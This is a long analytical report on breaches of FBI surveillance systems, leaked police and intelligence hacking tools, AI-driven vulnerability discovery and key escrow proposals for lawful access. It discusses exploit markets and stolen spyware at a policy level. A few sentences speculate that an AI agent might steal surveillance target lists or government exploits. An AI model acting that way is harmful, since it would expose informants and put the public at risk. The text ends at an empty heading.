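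Politico took the "major incident" label to suggest that the hackers had compromised large amounts of sensitive data, probably a major intelligence success for China. That is plausible, but a breach can qualify either because it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or other US interests, or because it exposes a significant amount of personal information. Politico noted that it was unclear which finding had led to the decision. The second notice did not describe the extent of the breach or which data the intruders might have compromised, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report based on the document.

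There is better evidence that the intruders came in through another organisation, because an FBI spokesperson said on the record that they had obtained access "through a third party". According to the first notice, they exploited the FBI's network security controls using the infrastructure of either a commercial internet provider's vendor or a provider that was itself a vendor. It is unclear which, because news outlets quote the phrase with the apostrophe in different places. Bell told CPO Magazine that the attackers had come through a vendor and "not through the FBI's own defenses". The notice contradicts the second part of that statement, because the intruders still had to get past the bureau's own controls.

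Nextgov/FCW reported that the FBI had so far identified exposed phone numbers, probably belonging to people it was monitoring. This is the most damaging detail, but it has weaker support because it comes from two unnamed people, one of whom was familiar with the notification to Congress, and the FBI's public statement does not mention phone numbers. The report is consistent with the system's purpose, since pen register data consists largely of phone numbers. Nobody has said publicly how many targets were affected or whether the intruders copied the numbers or only had access to them.

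TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* cites a Fox News report that the breach was confined to FBI systems in the Virgin Islands and did not reach headquarters. The FBI has not confirmed the location. If the report is right, the intruders may have seen only a small part of the bureau's surveillance data, although a system in a small office can hold data from cases elsewhere.

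The Justice Department responded with forensic examinations and a working group on cyber resilience. No fuller account had appeared by late November 2026, when the Associated Press still described the incident only as an investigation the FBI had disclosed in March.

### How strong is the case against China?

Neither notice to Congress named a culprit, and the FBI has not done so in public. The link to China comes from an early March Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed people familiar with the investigation. They said US investigators believed hackers affiliated with the Chinese government were responsible. In the version To Vima published, the same people cautioned that the investigation was at an early stage and that its preliminary conclusions could change. The Standard's *US suspects China in breach of FBI surveillance network* reports that the FBI declined to comment and the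 Chinese embassy did not immediately respond.

Later coverage often dropped the caution. SOFX reported that investigators had focused on Salt Typhoon, but said nobody had formally named a group. CNN reported in March that any link to Salt Typhoon was unclear. An unnamed US official told Politico it was "embarrassing" for the bureau to be breached by hackers it was supposed to be tracking. Members of Congress from both parties also called China the likely or actual culprit, but some may have been relying on the same press reports. Nextgov/FCW said in April that it had not independently confirmed a definitive link.

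China is still the leading suspect in the FBI breach. Its hackers had shown an interest in this kind of data, and the route through a communications provider resembles their earlier work. This evidence is circumstantial, because other intelligence services and large criminal groups would also like to know whom the FBI is watching, and many intruders with no connection to China break in through suppliers. The attribution of Salt Typhoon to China is firmer, because US officials have made it publicly and imposed sanctions based on it.

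### What a list of targets is worth

A foreign intelligence service may value pen register data more than most recorded calls, because the data can show whom the FBI has under surveillance.

A list of targets' phone numbers can be useful to a foreign intelligence service even though it may not reveal who the targets are. The service already knows which phones its own officers and informants use, so it can search the list for those numbers. A match means that the FBI has probably noticed that person. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who heads threat intelligence at the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that such information can help a service decide whom to "cut ties with, or bring back". The service could also leave a compromised agent in place and use that person to feed the FBI false information.

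If none of its people's numbers are on the list, an intelligence service also has some reason to think they are safe. It cannot be sure it has the complete list, though, because the breached FBI system was unclassified and the bureau may well keep its most sensitive counterintelligence cases elsewhere.

Pen register data may also warn suspects unusually early. US investigators need probable cause for a wiretap, but for a pen register they need only certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing investigation. They can therefore use one while they are still checking whether a suspicion is justified, and a suspect who learns of it then has time to destroy evidence or leave the country.

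The records include everyone who was in contact with the target. Anyone who reads them can map networks of associates, some of whom may be cooperating with investigators. CPO Magazine mentions an earlier breach at AT&T in which hackers obtained FBI agents' call and text logs, which also contained no conversations but potentially exposed informants and witnesses.

A breach like this is difficult to repair. The FBI can close the intruders' route into its network and replace stolen passwords, but it cannot take back what a foreign service has learned about who is under investigation. The harm is also hard to measure. A suspect who abruptly stops using a phone may have been warned, but so may one who carries on as before, under instructions to act normally.

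Chinese hackers had apparently targeted this kind of list more than fifteen years earlier. In January 2010, Google announced that intruders operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. In May 2013, The Washington Post reported, citing current and former US officials, that the intruders had also reached a Google database with years of information about US surveillance orders, including some from the secret court that approves foreign intelligence wiretaps. The officials believed that China wanted to find out which of its operatives in the United States were under surveillance. Google has not publicly confirmed the database breach.

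Microsoft executive David Aucsmith had given a similar account shortly before, at a conference in April 2013. He said that hackers who attacked Microsoft in the same period had been looking for accounts under lawful wiretap orders, and he called the idea brilliant counterintelligence. He reasoned that breaking into the FBI was presumably hard, so a spy agency might instead break into the companies that had received the court orders. Aucsmith later said that his account had been imprecise and did not reflect any specific Microsoft finding about the attackers' motives. It therefore adds only a little to the anonymous claims about Google, but the reasoning holds up well, and by 2026 intruders had apparently tried to break into both the FBI and the companies.

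The Google case also bears on the argument about CALEA, because the law exempts email services and so did not require Google to build a wiretap function. Google still had a list of surveillance targets, since it had to answer court orders and keep track of them. The intruders got in through a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, which had nothing to do with lawful access. As with Salt Typhoon, an ordinary break-in led to records that were valuable because they showed whom the government was watching. A country could abolish every built-in wiretap function and still have this problem as long as companies receive secret orders.

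The value of such a list depends heavily on who holds it. China would gain most from a list that included Chinese agents, and a drug gang would gain most from one that included its own members. Someone with nobody to protect, such as a thief looking for credit card numbers or perhaps an AI agent, would have less use for it, except to sell it.

### The crime database intrusion of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 CNN reported another FBI breach, in which hackers got into the National Crime Information Center, a database the bureau runs for police forces across the country. A person familiar with the matter confirmed this to the Associated Press the next day, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). On 24 November the FBI's director, Kash Patel, acknowledged an active investigation but would not discuss who was responsible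 or what they had taken, according to Starks's *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation* (2026).

Police officers use the database to look up warrants, fugitives, missing people, stolen property and criminal histories. Controlling it would not let anyone listen to a call or collect a suspect's phone records, so the intrusion is not another case of hackers taking over a wiretap function. No public evidence connects the intrusion with the February breach. Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, counts it as the bureau's second cyber incident of the year, after a criminal group stole data from the FBI's job site in September, but that count omits the February breach.

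Greig also describes an incident that more closely resembles the February one. In August 2026, a ransomware attack, in which criminals typically lock or steal data and demand payment, hit the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. That agency also declared a "major incident" and said the affected system contained information about targets of its investigations. Criminals can therefore obtain lists of targets even if they had no particular interest in surveillance when they broke in.

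The crime database poses a different danger from a wiretap system, because police act on its contents within minutes, often at the roadside. In *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach*, Stevenson (2026) cites a former FBI official's warning that attackers might threaten the accuracy of the records as well as their secrecy. An altered entry could lead an officer to release a wanted person or treat an innocent person as a fugitive. When Stevenson wrote, it was unclear whether the intruders had copied or changed any records, and Patel did not clarify this three days later.

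## What happens when police hacking tools leak, and is AI making them scarce?

The Athens and Salt Typhoon intruders had to break into particular networks, and they could lose their access once someone noticed. A hacking tool is a set of files that a thief can copy and use elsewhere, and the owner may never find out because the original still works. Governments and their suppliers have lost such tools repeatedly since 2015, and spies and criminals have used several of them. Some of the most damaging were made for intelligence agencies, but many of the suppliers also sell to police. In August 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green raised the nearly opposite concern that AI may help software makers fix so many flaws that police hacking stops working, and that governments may then demand built-in access instead.

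### Who finds, sells and buys exploits

A researcher who finds a serious flaw can report it to the software's maker or sell it to someone who will keep it secret. Apple's top reward for a report is $2 million, for a set of exploits comparable to the most sophisticated spyware attacks, according to Schneier. Buyers who keep flaws secret can pay more. Crowdfense, which buys exploits to supply to governments, advertised $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a way to break into iPhones. Exploits for web browsers cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*.

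Brokers resell exploits individually. Spyware companies such as Israel's NSO Group combine several exploits with software that collects a phone's data and sell the package as a finished product. Most governments that want zero-days have to buy them because they lack the talent to develop their own, according to an article excerpted by Schneier. The United States can develop its own but buys as well. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, uses the commercial spyware Graphite (Schneier, 2026).

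An exploit loses most of its value to police once the software's maker fixes the flaw it relies on, since a suspect's phone may install the fix overnight. This happened to the exploit that opened the San Bernardino iPhone. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the FBI's contractor, Azimuth Security, had relied partly on a flaw in code from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed the flaw in a routine update soon after the phone was opened.

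Buyers and sellers of exploits plan for the flaws being fixed. Leaked emails from Hacking Team show that the Italian spyware company bought a Flash Player exploit for $45,000 in monthly instalments, which limits the buyer's loss if a fix comes early. Spyware companies also keep spare exploits. According to the Atlantic Council, NSO Group reportedly held several zero-day exploits at once and switched between them as phone makers issued fixes.

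In 2017, RAND, a US research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that they remained useful for 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than about eighteen months. RAND also estimated that outsiders would find and disclose only about 6 percent of a given stockpile within a year. The market depends on that low rate, because a government can keep a flaw secret for years only if other people searching the same software tend to miss it.

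After a flaw is fixed, an exploit for it may be nearly worthless to the police agency that paid for it but still dangerous to the public. Police usually need to get into one particular phone, and the exploit won't work if the owner has installed the update. A thief can try thousands of phones and profit from the ones that haven't been updated.

### Tools that need the phone in hand

Unlike forensic extraction tools, spyware such as Graphite works remotely, so its operator can be in another country and the target may notice nothing. This difference matters a lot if the tools are stolen, though much of the public argument treats them as one thing. A stolen extraction tool is useful to someone who also has the phone, such as a thief, a border guard or an abusive partner, while a stolen remote exploit can threaten anyone whose phone is vulnerable to it and connected to the internet.

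An AI agent cannot pick up a phone and plug it in, so it would have little use for an extraction tool without a human accomplice. The computers in a forensic lab are a more plausible target because they hold data that police have already copied.

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, is the best-known maker of extraction tools. It says its products are for lawful investigations and do not install malware or carry out real-time surveillance. This is a fair description, but customers can still misuse the products. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's tools to unlock the phones of a journalist and activists, and had then installed spyware on some of the phones. Cellebrite investigated and announced in February 2025 that it had stopped the customers involved from using its products.

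Cellebrite has also had trouble keeping track of its equipment. Forbes reported in 2019 that used Cellebrite devices were selling on eBay for as little as $100, when a new one cost about $6,000, and that some still held data from earlier investigations. Cellebrite had told customers to return old devices rather than resell them. An extraction device that is several years old may still open an old phone that has not been updated, though it will not open a current one.

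In April 2021 Signal, the maker of an encrypted messaging app, examined Cellebrite's software and found that it lacked common security protections and included components that were years out of date. According to Signal, data on a phone being examined could take control of the computer running the software and change past, current and future reports without leaving an obvious trace. Signal had a motive to embarrass Cellebrite, which had recently advertised its ability to read Signal messages from unlocked phones. But Signal demonstrated the problem on video, and Cellebrite soon issued an update. No public evidence shows that anyone has corrupted a real investigation this way.

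Signal offered to give Cellebrite details of the flaws it had found in Cellebrite's software if Cellebrite would report the flaws it used, now and in future, to the makers of the affected products. Cellebrite could hardly accept, because its extraction tools depend on those flaws staying unfixed.

### Hacking Team, the NSA and the CIA

On 5 July 2015 a hacker using the name Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files, including emails, a customer list and the source code of its spyware. The customers included the FBI, the US Drug Enforcement Administration, and agencies in Sudan and Ethiopia. The files also contained exploits for unknown flaws in Adobe's Flash player, which was then installed on a large share of the world's computers. Criminals were using the first of these exploits within about two days, before Adobe could release a fix. Italy revoked the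 company's general export licence in 2016, but Hacking Team survived, and it later changed owners and became Memento Labs.

The NSA suffered a much more damaging loss. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the agency's hacking tools. The tools it released on 14 April 2017 included EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

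On 12 May 2017, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed on 27 June. It started in Ukraine and spread to international companies, including the shipping line Maersk. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion, and the United States and its allies attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so the NSA exploit does not account for all of the damage.

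Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers obtained the tools. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of them since at least March 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 release. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. If so, an agency can give away an exploit by using it against a capable target, even if it stores its tools securely.

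A CIA employee stole the agency's hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in March 2017. In 2024 a judge sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, to 40 years in prison for the theft, the leak and other crimes. An internal CIA review found that the hacking unit had put building tools ahead of protecting them. It also concluded that the agency might never have known of the theft if the thief had passed the material to a foreign state instead of publishing it. Most of the cases that become public, like the Athens taps, involve somebody who made a mistake or wanted attention.

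### The Trenchant thefts and the Coruna kit

Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and close allies. It grew partly out of Azimuth, the company that reportedly unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone. Between 2022 and 2025, Trenchant's general manager, Peter Williams, stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker that openly supplied the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and he received about $1.3 million. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million, but that figure doesn't measure the harm to people whose devices the tools could break into.

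Williams was a senior manager with wide access to Trenchant's network, so defences against outside hackers would not have stopped him. The company put him in charge of investigating a suspected leak.

In March 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna that at least three parties had used. Google first saw parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. In the summer of 2025 a suspected Russian espionage group used the kit against iPhone users in Ukraine. By the end of the year Google had found it on many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, where criminals were using it to steal cryptocurrency. The mobile security company iVerify estimated that the criminal campaign alone had infected about 42,000 phones.

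The Coruna kit contained 23 exploits and worked on iPhones running software released between 2019 and late 2023, but not on up-to-date phones. By the time criminals had it, it would have been a poor tool for police targeting one careful suspect, but it was still good enough to steal from the general public.

Google did not find out how the kit had changed hands, but suggested that there was an active market for second-hand exploits. TechCrunch later reported, citing two former L3Harris employees, that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part. The link to Williams is a reasonable guess, since the dates of his thefts would fit a route through the Russian broker, but no court document or official statement has confirmed that the stolen components were part of Coruna. Google has good evidence of who used the kit and when, but the kit's origin is less certain.

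### Green's argument that lawful hacking may fail

These losses suggest governments should rely less on secret flaws. Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI may force them to, and that whatever replaces hacking could be worse. He made this argument on X and then in a blog essay in the first half of August 2026.

Police hacking tools are part of an informal compromise over encryption. In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, warned that encryption was making investigators "go dark". Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage nevertheless brought end-to-end encryption to huge numbers of people, and Apple locked down its devices further. Police kept some access by hacking targets' phones. Green sees this as a shaky truce, according to Begeek's *IA et cybersécurité* (2026): governments did not force companies to build in access everywhere, and instead paid for a hacking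 industry.

Lawful hacking depends on flaws that software makers have not fixed. AI models can now search for these flaws at a scale that human researchers could not, and makers can use the models before an attacker does. If makers fix what the models find, police will have fewer flaws to use. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, points out that police would then lose access because the software around the encryption had become harder to break, even though the encryption was no stronger. Green expects major software to run short of remotely exploitable flaws within about two years.

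Police and intelligence agencies would still want access, so Green expects them to press for laws requiring companies to build it in. This Week in Security (2026) compares the outcome he fears to the period after Edward Snowden's leaks, when police were also increasingly shut out. Built-in access would give foreign adversaries new ways to attack American systems, just as AI was making those systems easier to defend. Green does not offer a solution.

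The argument is mostly about remote hacking. Police with a seized phone can try methods that are unavailable over a network, so extraction tools might keep working for longer. Investigators can also sometimes recover useful data without defeating a phone's protections. For example, the FBI recovered deleted Signal messages from an iPhone's store of notifications, according to an item in Schneier.

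### What people in the trade think

Exploit researchers disagree about the prediction, with no clear majority in Begeek's account of their replies. Luna Tong, who has worked for two companies known for developing exploits for governments, agrees with Green and calls the present a gold rush that will not last. Another researcher, with more than ten years' experience, fears that AI will eventually favour defenders and leave human exploit researchers with less to do.

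Three current offensive security workers and one former one expect less change. They think AI will find the easy flaws faster, but the complex flaws that governments pay the most for will remain. Hamid Kashfi, who founded the security company DarkCell and works at Xbow, estimates that for every flaw AI finds and someone reports, there are probably twenty that go unreported. His number is a guess, but counts of reported flaws do leave out the ones governments buy, which defenders don't know about.

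Two researchers who find flaws for zero-day companies are less worried about AI than about the protections that phone makers now build into hardware and operating systems. If they are right, exploits for the best-protected phones may become scarce regardless of AI. The high prices for iPhone exploits also suggest that they were hard to develop before models became good at finding flaws.

Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, believes that attackers currently have the advantage. AI is finding flaws, but programmers who rely on AI-written code are also introducing new ones, and fixing flaws can be slow and complicated. This objection seems stronger for ordinary business software than for phones. A few large companies with specialist security teams write the core software on most phones, and they change it more slowly than the apps that run on it. Galperin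 still expects governments to renew their demands for exceptional access.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, also accepts the political half of the argument but doubts the timing. Moussouris thinks that phones and laptops are far from free of flaws and that a real turning point will not come before the next US presidential election, in 2028. That is only slightly later than Green's estimate of about two years.

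Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense defends the market most directly, saying that no state will give up surveillance and that exploiting flaws is the most democratic system available. Crowdfense makes money from this system, but Stagno has a point, because exploits are expensive enough to give police a reason to save them for important cases, whereas built-in access would cost little for each additional target. Coruna is a fair counterexample, since exploits can become cheap enough for mass use once they reach criminals.

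### How many flaws has AI found, and who fixes them?

AI is finding many software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. ProPublica viewed a recording of a mid-May Microsoft meeting about the project. According to its article, republished by Techdirt (2026), a slide showed that the model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. Wired-Gov reports that Mythos helped identify 271 flaws in Firefox, where an earlier Claude model had found 22.

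The later Firefox search found about twelve times as many flaws as the earlier one, 271 compared with 22, but the two may have differed in scope and effort. Fourteen of the 22 were of high severity, while the severity of the 271 was not disclosed. Many flaws are also useless to a spyware company on their own, because breaking into a modern phone usually takes several used together. The number of bugs in a program is therefore a poor guide to how many working tools it will support. The need for several flaws can help defenders, since a software maker can disable an expensive tool by fixing any one of them.

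Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the evidence on Mythos in June 2026. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This is a problem for Green's argument, which depends on AI being good at finding flaws, and a model that is better at exploiting them also helps attackers. But Epoch used only public evidence, and Microsoft's internal counts suggest that the gain in finding flaws was substantial.

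A manager at the Microsoft meeting said that Mythos was finding bugs faster than the company could fix them, and that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. Smaller software companies are likely to have the same problem, since Microsoft is one of the world's richest. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that Mozilla, Oracle and the British government were pleased with the model, but that its use on open-source software has exposed how little funding the maintainers receive.

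In September 2026, Schneier (2026) wrote that the industry was releasing unprecedented numbers of fixes, and called this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He predicts that the number of known flaws will keep rising as models improve, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find, but he does not say when. In May, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) had already argued that defenders would eventually have the advantage because the models will also learn to write more secure software. None of the figures so far shows the number of known flaws starting to fall.

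A fix also creates a risk for anyone who delays installing it. AI models are good at working out the original flaw from a fix, so attackers may have an exploit almost as soon as the update is out. Schneier agrees with Microsoft that the time available to install updates has shrunk to nearly nothing. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft's fix using a leaked exploit, but attackers may no longer need a leak. Police could in principle benefit from the same delay, but only against suspects who do not update their phones.

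Some of the flaws AI finds never reach the makers. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that Google's researchers said in May 2026 that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day in a popular open-source system, possibly the first known case. Google Cloud describes adversaries using AI as an expert-level aid to this kind of work. Risky Bulletin's *Researcher drops giant cache of zero day exploits* (2026) reports that the number of flaws not disclosed to a project's owners has "exploded" this year. This supports Kashfi's view only in part, because researchers published the flaws in that report, and the maker can fix a flaw once it is public. The flaws most useful to police are unpublished, and there is no good count of them.

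Extraction tools, at least, still worked in October 2026. iPhones restart into a more secure state after 72 hours without use, so a seized phone becomes harder to open if it sits in a police lab's backlog. According to Schneier (2026), 404 Media reported that Magnet Forensics, which makes the police tool GrayKey, had found a way around this. One product is weak evidence about the whole market, but Green's argument depends on companies like Apple being ahead by now. Six months after Project Glasswing began, a company was still selling police a new way around one of Apple's main protections.

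Demand is unlikely to fall. In August 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would let vetted US companies carry out surveillance and destructive cyberattacks against foreign criminal groups and other non-state targets, according to This Week in Security. Those companies will presumably want exploits too. More buyers would raise prices and encourage more people to look for exploits, with or without AI. The Atlantic Council expects AI to help supply as well, because it reduces the skill needed at every stage and lets a moderately funded spyware company develop products that once took rare talent.

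On this evidence, AI has not yet made police hacking tools scarce, and in the short run it has probably made exploits in general more plentiful. Green could still be right about the best-defended phones, where makers fix flaws quickly and owners install updates automatically. Remote access to a new iPhone might then cost more than most police forces can pay, while older phones and neglected business software remain easy to break into. Prices for the most expensive exploits, and how long a spyware company takes to replace one after a fix, would be better measures of scarcity than bug counts, but companies rarely publish either.

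The supply of flaws also affects how much an AI agent would gain by stealing a government's tools. A model that can find and exploit flaws in neglected software has less need to steal exploits for it. Exploits for well-defended phones would still be worth stealing, and worth more if Green is right.

Green's political prediction depends less on AI than the rest of the argument does. The FBI and the European Commission were already asking for access to encrypted data while hacking tools were plentiful. A shortage would strengthen their case, but they would probably make it anyway.

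## Can a decryption key kept for police be kept from everyone else?

Green expects governments to demand built-in access if hacking gets harder, and built-in access usually means a spare key. Somebody has to produce that key whenever a court orders it and keep it from everyone else for as long as the encrypted data matters, which may be decades. Cryptographers and governments have argued since 1993 about whether anyone can do this reliably. Attackers have now stolen or replaced comparable keys, so there is some evidence from practice.

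### How key escrow works

In key escrow, someone other than the users holds a copy of a decryption key, or the means to rebuild it, and releases it under legal conditions. Similar arrangements are already common. By default, for example, Apple holds a key to the iPhone backups on its iCloud servers (Green, 2025, *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K.*). This lets Apple help a customer who has lost both phone and password. It also lets police ask Apple for nearly everything on the phone, and a hacker who got into the right servers could take the same data, in either case without the owner noticing.

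The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993, was an attempt to let police decrypt phone calls without exposing users to hackers. It encrypted calls with a secret cipher that the NSA had designed. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split its copy of that key into two parts, each useless without the other, and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to an office of the Treasury.

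When two people with Clipper phones talked, the phones agreed on a new key for that call. Each chip also sent a short block of data for the police, which contained the call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, the chip's serial number and a check value. Police who had recorded the call could read the serial number, get the two parts of the permanent key by showing both agencies their legal authority, and combine the parts to decrypt the call's key.

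The permanent key decrypted every call the phone made, including calls recorded before the court order began and calls made after it expired. The time limit on a wiretap therefore depended on the police deleting the key afterwards.

Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reviewed the design of the Clipper chip in 1994. The chip would not decrypt a call unless it received a correct check value, which was meant to stop users from leaving out the block of data intended for police. Blaze found that the check value was so short that a modified device could find, by trial and error, a block that passed the check but was useless to police. Its user would then have the government's strong encryption without the escrow.

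This flaw threatened police access rather than callers' privacy, and Blaze did not break the cipher or obtain anyone's key. But the NSA was probably the most experienced designer of codes in the world, and an outsider had found a serious mistake in its access mechanism within about a year. In *Governments continue losing efforts to gain backdoor access to secure communications*, Forno attributes the chip's failure outside the US government partly to its classified cipher, which independent experts could not review. As far as the public knows, the two agencies never lost a key, but so few people used the chip that this is little evidence that they could have protected keys for a whole country.

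### The objections in "Keys Under Doormats"

In July 2015, when the FBI and the British government were again asking for access to encrypted data, fifteen cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, Green, Landau and Schneier, published a report called "Keys Under Doormats". It raised three main engineering objections to escrow but did not argue that escrow was mathematically impossible.

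An access system makes software more complicated, and complicated software has more flaws. The system has to identify the right user, verify a request from one of thousands of police forces, and release one person's data without releasing anyone else's. Engineers would have trouble testing it because they would have to keep much of it secret. A mistake in it would also do more harm than a mistake in most complicated features that companies add, such as cloud backup, because it has to open users' data without the users noticing.

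Keys kept for police would also be a concentrated target, because a thief who breaks into the escrow store may get everybody's messages instead of those on one person's phone. The report's example was the theft of US government personnel records, disclosed that year, in which hackers took background-check files on more than 21 million people from a single agency.

The third objection is that an access system would weaken forward secrecy, the practice in modern messaging apps of constantly creating new keys and deleting each one soon after use. Someone who steals a phone's long-term keys on Friday cannot read messages that an eavesdropper recorded on Monday, because the keys for those messages no longer exist. An access system needs a way to recover the deleted keys, typically by attaching a copy of each one to its message, encrypted with an escrow key. A thief with the escrow key could then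 read Monday's messages, and perhaps years of other people's.

Escrow also conflicts with authenticated encryption, in which a single key both hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it. If police receive that key to read a message, they can also forge one. A defence lawyer would raise this in court, and a thief who stole the key could forge messages too. Designers could use separate keys for encryption and authentication, but they moved away from such arrangements because programmers often implemented them incorrectly.

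These arguments are strongest for messages in transit and weaker for a locked phone, which has to keep its data readable to its owner for years and so has no forward secrecy to lose. For this reason, the most serious proposals for safe access have focused on phones. In 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, which included former officials as well as critics such as Landau, also judged seized phones the most promising area for compromise, but it did not endorse a particular design.

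### Proposals for safer access

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, published the best-known phone scheme, called Clear, in 2018. The phone maker puts a public key, which can only lock data, in every phone and keeps the matching private key, which can unlock the data, in a guarded vault. Each phone stores a copy of its own passcode, locked with the public key. Police who have seized a phone and obtained a warrant send the locked passcode to the maker, which unlocks it and sends it back. The phone then disables itself permanently, so that nobody can alter the evidence and the owner can tell what happened.

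This design answers many of the objections in "Keys Under Doormats". Police cannot use it remotely or in secret, and they have to open phones one at a time. A thief who stole the private key would still need the phones themselves, much like someone with a stolen forensic extraction tool.

Green replied that the private key would still open every phone the company had sold, and that staff would have to use it constantly, since police in many countries seize thousands of phones. Ozzie answered that phone makers already protect the keys they use to sign software updates, which are just as dangerous. That is a fair point, because a thief with an update key could install almost anything. But a company signs updates on its own schedule with a few trusted staff, whereas it would use an access key all day to answer requests from strangers.

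Other critics found problems outside the vault. Clear depends on a security chip that reliably disables the phone, and makers of extraction tools have repeatedly found ways around such chips. The cryptographer Eran Tromer pointed out that a criminal could trick police into requesting the passcode of a phone other than the one they had seized. Ozzie had presented the scheme as a starting point, and engineers might be able to fix the flaw Tromer found. But it is the same sort of flaw Blaze had found in Clipper, where the procedure around a working cipher also failed.

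Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a more cautious design the same year. Police would need the maker's authorisation for the specific phone, and would have to keep physical possession of it for a set period before it would unlock. The delay would make the system nearly useless to a thief or border guard who wanted a quick look. Other cryptographers have suggested making each decryption expensive, so that a government could afford to read a few suspects' messages but not everyone's. This does more to limit mass surveillance than to prevent theft by a rich state, and the price has to stay high as computers and methods improve.

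Messages need a different approach. In November 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, set out six principles for the debate. They accepted that investigators could not expect access every time, that governments should not have unfettered access to user data, that access should not fundamentally change the trust between a service and its users, and that transparency was essential. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), they also argued that the details of any access scheme would probably become public.

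Their example was a messaging company that silently adds a police officer to a conversation. The company would not need to store a key or weaken the encryption, because the users' phones would encrypt each message for one more recipient. Critics call this the "ghost" proposal. It has an advantage over escrow because it avoids a concentrated store of keys.

In May 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, published a reply saying that the app would have to deceive users about who was in the conversation. This seems hard to reconcile with GCHQ's principle about trust. An attacker who gained control of the company's directory of users could also add a ghost. Since then, WhatsApp and Apple have introduced checks that help users detect an unexpected key or device, and a ghost system would have to defeat those checks or be exempted from them. Forno recounts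 that French legislators removed a similar proposal from a bill after security experts objected.

None of these designs has run at the scale of a large phone maker or messaging service. The schemes that require physical possession of the phone look much safer than Clipper or a general key for messages, and "Keys Under Doormats" does not rule them out. Their supporters still have to show that a company can use a very valuable key thousands of times a year without losing it.

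### An illustration: the odds with many key holders

Several organisations might each hold a key for police, for example because each messaging company runs its own system. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of being breached in a year, the chance that all of them avoid a breach is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a hypothetical 100 holders at 1 percent each, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

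| Yearly chance for each holder | 1 holder | 10 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |

The risk of a breach grows over time, just as it grows with the number of organisations that hold the key. One organisation with a 1 percent yearly risk has about a 10 percent chance of a breach over ten years, and the data may stay sensitive for longer than that.

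Key holders would probably buy similar equipment, hire the same contractors and run some of the same software, so one flaw could expose many of them at once. The 63 percent figure assumes instead that breaches are independent. In the extreme case, where all 100 holders always fail together, the chance of at least one breach in a year is only 1 percent, but that breach exposes every key. The average number of breached holders is one a year in both cases. The 63 percent figure can therefore overstate how often breaches occur and understate how bad a single year can be.

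For a split key like Clipper's, assuming that the two agencies' risks are independent can understate the danger. A thief needs both parts, so if each agency has an independent 1 percent chance of losing its part in a given year, the chance of losing both that year is 1 in 10,000. If the agencies share a weakness, it could be as high as 1 in 100. Splitting a key is still worthwhile, but it protects less when the agencies have the same weaknesses.

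Real attackers also look for the weakest holder and may keep trying until they succeed, so a risk estimated from ordinary break-ins could be far too low for a key that a foreign intelligence service badly wants. Nobody has good figures for p.

### Juniper's altered constant and Microsoft's stolen key

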